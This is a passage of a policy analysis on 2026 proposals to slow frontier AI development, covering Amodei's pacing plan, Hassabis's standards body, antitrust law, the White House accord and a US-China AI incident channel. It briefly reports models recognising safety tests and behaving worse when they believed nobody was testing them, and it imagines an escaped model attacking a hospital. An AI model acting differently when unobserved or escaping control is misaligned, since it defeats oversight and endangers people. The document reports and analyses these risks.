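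Anthropic has taken some smaller steps on its own, such as delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* as saying that the company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and improve its alignment. He says no incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he would extend it if necessary.

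Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

The training delay is a pause in one project by this report's definitions. When Amodei rejects pausing, he seems to mean halting AI development as a whole, so the delay does not contradict his position. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake delay.

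### Would rivals still continue?

In January, Amodei thought a slowdown would fail because others would keep going. He now has a fairly clear answer for rival companies, which is a law that would slow them all. Until one exists, he limits himself to steps that Anthropic can take alone. Downes (2026), commenting on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

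His answer for rival states is weaker. In Part 2 he says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In September he wanted an extra year or two. If American labs delayed by a year while Chinese labs continued at full speed, they would lose their lead, and a second year would put China ahead. His plan therefore works only if the lead grows or China slows down too.

Export controls could help, as Amodei argued in January. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But an advantage in chips takes time to produce a bigger lead in models, and Amodei thinks dangerous systems could arrive within a year.

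An American slowdown might also slow China directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American models Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. Companies can draw on them through distillation, for example, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This effect is strongest if Chinese labs are mostly following American ones, and it would fade as they caught up.

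The remaining option is an agreement. In January, Amodei could not see how anyone would convince authoritarian states to stop. He now asks them for less, since a state might agree to slow the race even if it would never agree to end it. But he also wants to keep the export controls, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States would have to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal. Amodei's plan therefore answers his January objection only if China agrees to slow down while the United States tries to keep it behind, or if the controls work much faster than they have so far.

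Some critics think he still worries too little about China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who wants the United States to win the race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would result in military domination. The answers affect how long a slowdown can safely last. The United States can slow down for longer than its lead lasts if a few months in second place would do little harm, but not if recursive self-improvement turns a small lead into a permanent one, as Amodei feared in January.

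### How much time the measures gain

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop. He supports much of Part 2 but disagrees with Amodei's claim that "the right choices" can make the risks "very small," apparently without much help from abroad. He thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China kept racing, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

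His group also estimated how far the waiting periods would push back two milestones. These are medians from wide ranges:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up as AI takes off | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

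The estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, two months is only a sixth of one year, the low end of the "year or two" that Amodei wants. He might reply that an agency could lengthen the wait, and that blocking unsafe models would gain more time.

The six-week training delay does even less by this measure. Lifland's group found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks their model slightly understates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but that reflects Anthropic's sacrifice rather than the benefit to everyone else. Neither figure shows whether the weights are now harder to steal, though securing them was one of the main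 reasons for the delay.

Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The comparison assumes that driving slowly doesn't help anyone see the edge. Amodei's case for pacing is that it does, because researchers learn from each model before they build the next, though 14 days gives them little time to learn.

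### The race to the top

Amodei's reason for staying in the race is what he calls the "race to the top." Anthropic adopts a safety practice, shows that a company can afford it, and uses competition to make others copy it. When a practice attracts new employees to Anthropic, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

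Mowshowitz responds to that admission by arguing that Anthropic draws other labs into two races at once, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei says the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post defends Amodei with illustrative numbers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic would win half the time, the overall chance is 70% if it stays in the race and 60% if it leaves. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't affect its rivals. If leaving would slow the race enough to raise the chance of a good outcome above 70%, Anthropic should leave. If its example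 makes rivals safer, as Amodei believes, the case for staying is stronger than in this calculation. Amodei points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it does this sometimes but not always.

Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that careful companies can make the risks very small. Amodei does give an argument in the January essay. He writes that models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, so developers can train them toward a good one and then look inside them to check whether it took hold. But he also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and that another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe nobody was testing it. A company could therefore make the risk very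 small and still have trouble confirming it.

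## Demis Hassabis's view, and what it would take for labs to slow together

Hassabis would like the last steps toward AGI to be slower and more collaborative, but he doubts that any one company can make this happen. He has explained his view mostly in interviews, and in one essay from July 2026.

### Why he did not sign the 2023 letter

In October 2023, Hassabis told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change and must not respond as slowly. He suggested starting with a scientific panel like the UN's on climate change. An international center for safety research could follow, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, and perhaps one day a body that audits AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits nuclear programs. Altman had proposed a similar inspection body a few months earlier.

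Yet Hassabis had refused to sign the pause letter that March. He explained why to Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, was covered in a Fortune (2026) newsletter in April. Hassabis said that only the signers would have stopped, and asked who would have monitored them. He also thought a pause could have made things worse. He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which chips kept improving, until a young programmer in a garage had as much computing power as a data center. The world would then depend on "random actors", whereas today only a few companies lead and their heads know each other.

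But the letter asked for a six-month pause, which is too short for Hassabis's scenario to be much of a problem. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows by about 19% in six months and 32-fold in ten years. Even after a 32-fold gain, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000, too many to fit in a garage. The scenario is more plausible, and a real problem for a decade-long ban, if researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with much less computing power.

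His question about monitoring is harder to answer. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but it did not explain how.

Hassabis did sign the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk. He told Mallaby that nobody knew the percentage, only that it was "nonzero". On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025 he again declined to give a number, and called the risk non-zero and probably non-negligible. Without a number, his position is hard to test against the break-even formula. Risks of 0.2% and 10% are both non-zero, but on the illustrative numbers used earlier, only the 10% risk could justify a one-year delay.

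### A slower pace, if others agree

In January 2026, Hassabis appeared with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the Forum's transcript, he said that a "slightly slower pace" than he expected might help society get the transition right, but that the labs would have to coordinate. He thought the technical risks were very tractable if researchers had enough time and worked together, and much less so if separate projects raced each other.

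Amodei said he wished Hassabis's longer timelines were right, but raised his objection about rival states. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis more directly that week whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to do the same. "I think so," he answered, and described his old hope that the best researchers would take the final steps together in something like CERN. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

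The writer Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), points out that this is an easy promise for Hassabis to make, since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon.

Hassabis's condition of worldwide agreement is also stricter than a short slowdown requires. If American labs lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, they could slow down together for a few months and still be ahead. Only a longer slowdown would need worldwide agreement. A single lab has less room to slow down alone, because its American rivals may be only weeks behind.

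### The standards body

By July, Hassabis was willing to begin with one country. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* asks the United States to create a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the funding. At first, they would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs "if deemed necessary."

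He told Axios that he wanted it running within months, ideally before the end of the year, with a mostly independent board. The idea quickly found support. Fortune reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. According to Lawfare, Google had published its own version in June, and by July the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

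Tests before release would come too late for some of the dangers Hassabis lists. One of his worries is controlling AI that improves itself, but a lab can use a new model to build its successor for months without releasing it. To coordinate a slowdown, the body would need to see which models labs train and how they use them internally. Hassabis doesn't explain how it would get that access, or who would decide that a slowdown had become necessary. His rules would cover foreign models too, but mainly by controlling which ones reach the American market, so a Chinese lab that sold nothing in the United States could ignore them.

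Hassabis has also had less direct control over the pace of Google's work since August, when he stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the restructuring followed model delays and several high-profile departures. He can still argue for caution in his new roles.

*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), covers an interview Hassabis gave the Wall Street Journal in October. He now expected AGI in two to three years, down from the five to ten he had spoken of in Davos. He also said that laws written before people understand the technology would almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none.

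These two views are in tension, because if AGI is two years away, waiting to understand it may leave no time to regulate it. Hassabis could reply that his standards body is meant to solve this problem, since it would learn from voluntary tests of models before its rules became law. That makes the end-of-year target in his July proposal more important.

### AlphaFold and the cost of a year's delay

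Hassabis cites medicine most often as a benefit of AI. In April 2025 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. His best evidence is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape affects what it does and which drugs can attach to it, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

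AlphaFold speeds up an early step in finding a drug, but it does not show whether the drug will be safe or effective. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet created in 2021 to turn this research into medicines, has therefore taken much longer to produce results that patients would notice. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to have its first drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In October 2026, 澎湃新闻 reported that several candidates for cancer and immune diseases were still in the studies that come before an application for human trials. The company planned to file its first application and begin its first trial by the end of 2026. It had raised about $2.7 billion from outside investors, so lack of money was probably not the main obstacle.

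A drug that enters its first trial now might reach patients in the early 2030s, and most drugs that enter trials fail. Delaying better AI could still do harm, and how much depends on what that AI would change. Suppose hospitals can test 50 new drugs a year and 10% of them work, so patients get five new medicines. An AI that proposes 500 more candidates of the same quality adds nothing until trials expand. If AI instead chooses better candidates and raises the success rate to 20%, patients get five more medicines a year, and a year's delay means losing those five. AlphaFold's predictions can't show which case is closer to the truth, and by October Isomorphic had no trial results that could.

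AlphaFold and Isomorphic's newer drug-design system are also specialized, so governments could pause the training of larger general-purpose models without restricting either system. In February, Isomorphic reported that its newer system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins in the hardest cases, so specialized tools can improve a good deal without AGI.

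Hassabis would say that AGI could do far more than these tools, and he may be right. But he also said in Davos that AI still couldn't come up with new scientific theories, and that testing ideas in the natural sciences takes time. AlphaFold's success is a good reason to expect great benefits from AI in medicine, but it is weak evidence that pausing the training of frontier models for a year would delay cures by a year.

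### Whether AI is speeding up Google's research

The case for slowing soon is stronger if AI is already accelerating its own development. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The lab's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

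The following month, Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported his remark in November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both statements could be true, since AI might do much of the work behind each new model while further gains become harder to find, which could keep progress on trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of work that came after the October figures. Still, the October report is better evidence about speed because it relies on a measured trend, unlike his remark.

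Amodei, by contrast, says progress has been drastically faster since the summer. If labs measure their own acceleration so differently, a speed limit on self-improvement would need an outside body to measure acceleration the same way at every lab. Such a limit would also affect labs unequally. A 60-day wait before using a new model for research would do little harm to a lab whose models barely speed up its work, but much more to one that depends on them.

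### The September call and antitrust law

Altman and Musk, two of Amodei's main rivals, soon supported his September 12 call for pacing. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Musk posted "Dario is right". She does not name Hassabis among the supporters. His answer to Chang suggests that he would accept a joint slowdown, though he could do so without backing Amodei's plan.

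Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Public statements alone don't prove such an agreement, so the subscribers would have to show that the companies coordinated. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep their executives out of private talks about the pace of development.

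Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. He is probably right about much of that work, since a lab can publish a way to detect deceptive models, or delay its own model, without making an agreement with a rival. Amodei's request matters more for the joint limits he wants. If four labs promise each other to wait 60 days before using a new model, they are directly restricting competition, even if for a good reason.

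A waiver would remove a legal risk, but it wouldn't help any lab check whether the others were keeping their promises. It could also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to keep prices high or newcomers out. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same limits on every lab would avoid much of that legal risk, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. They are also generally free to lobby together for such a law.

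### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Pichai, Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, each company that trains or deploys frontier models should monitor them during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

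The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This gives them a public reason to talk, with the president's approval, though his approval does not exempt them from antitrust law. The outside auditors could also help with pacing, because auditors who already check a lab's monitoring during training could check whether it had started a run it promised to delay.

But the accord contains no such promise for them to check. It sets no limit on the speed of development and creates no legal requirements, so a lab that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei told reporters it was only "a start",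 while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Four days earlier, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that officials had discussed giving early warning of threats. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new contacts could keep problems from escalating.

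The channel could help in an incident like the Hugging Face one. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack and share what it knew about stopping it. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe Washington. The channel also carries only what each side chooses to report, so it can't reveal a secret training run.

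The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Satellites could count missile silos, which helped make that agreement possible. They can also spot large data centers, but a data center looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or running an old one for customers. To tell the difference, inspectors would need chip records, logs of training runs or people inside the labs. American labs may come to accept outsiders with that kind of access, but each government would have to trust that the other's inspectors were not there to steal model weights.

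Trump does not seem interested in negotiating this. Within a week of the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). American labs could still slow down within whatever lead they have over Chinese labs, and outside evaluators could check that they did. If they slowed down more than that, they would be relying on Chinese labs to slow down too, without any way to confirm it.
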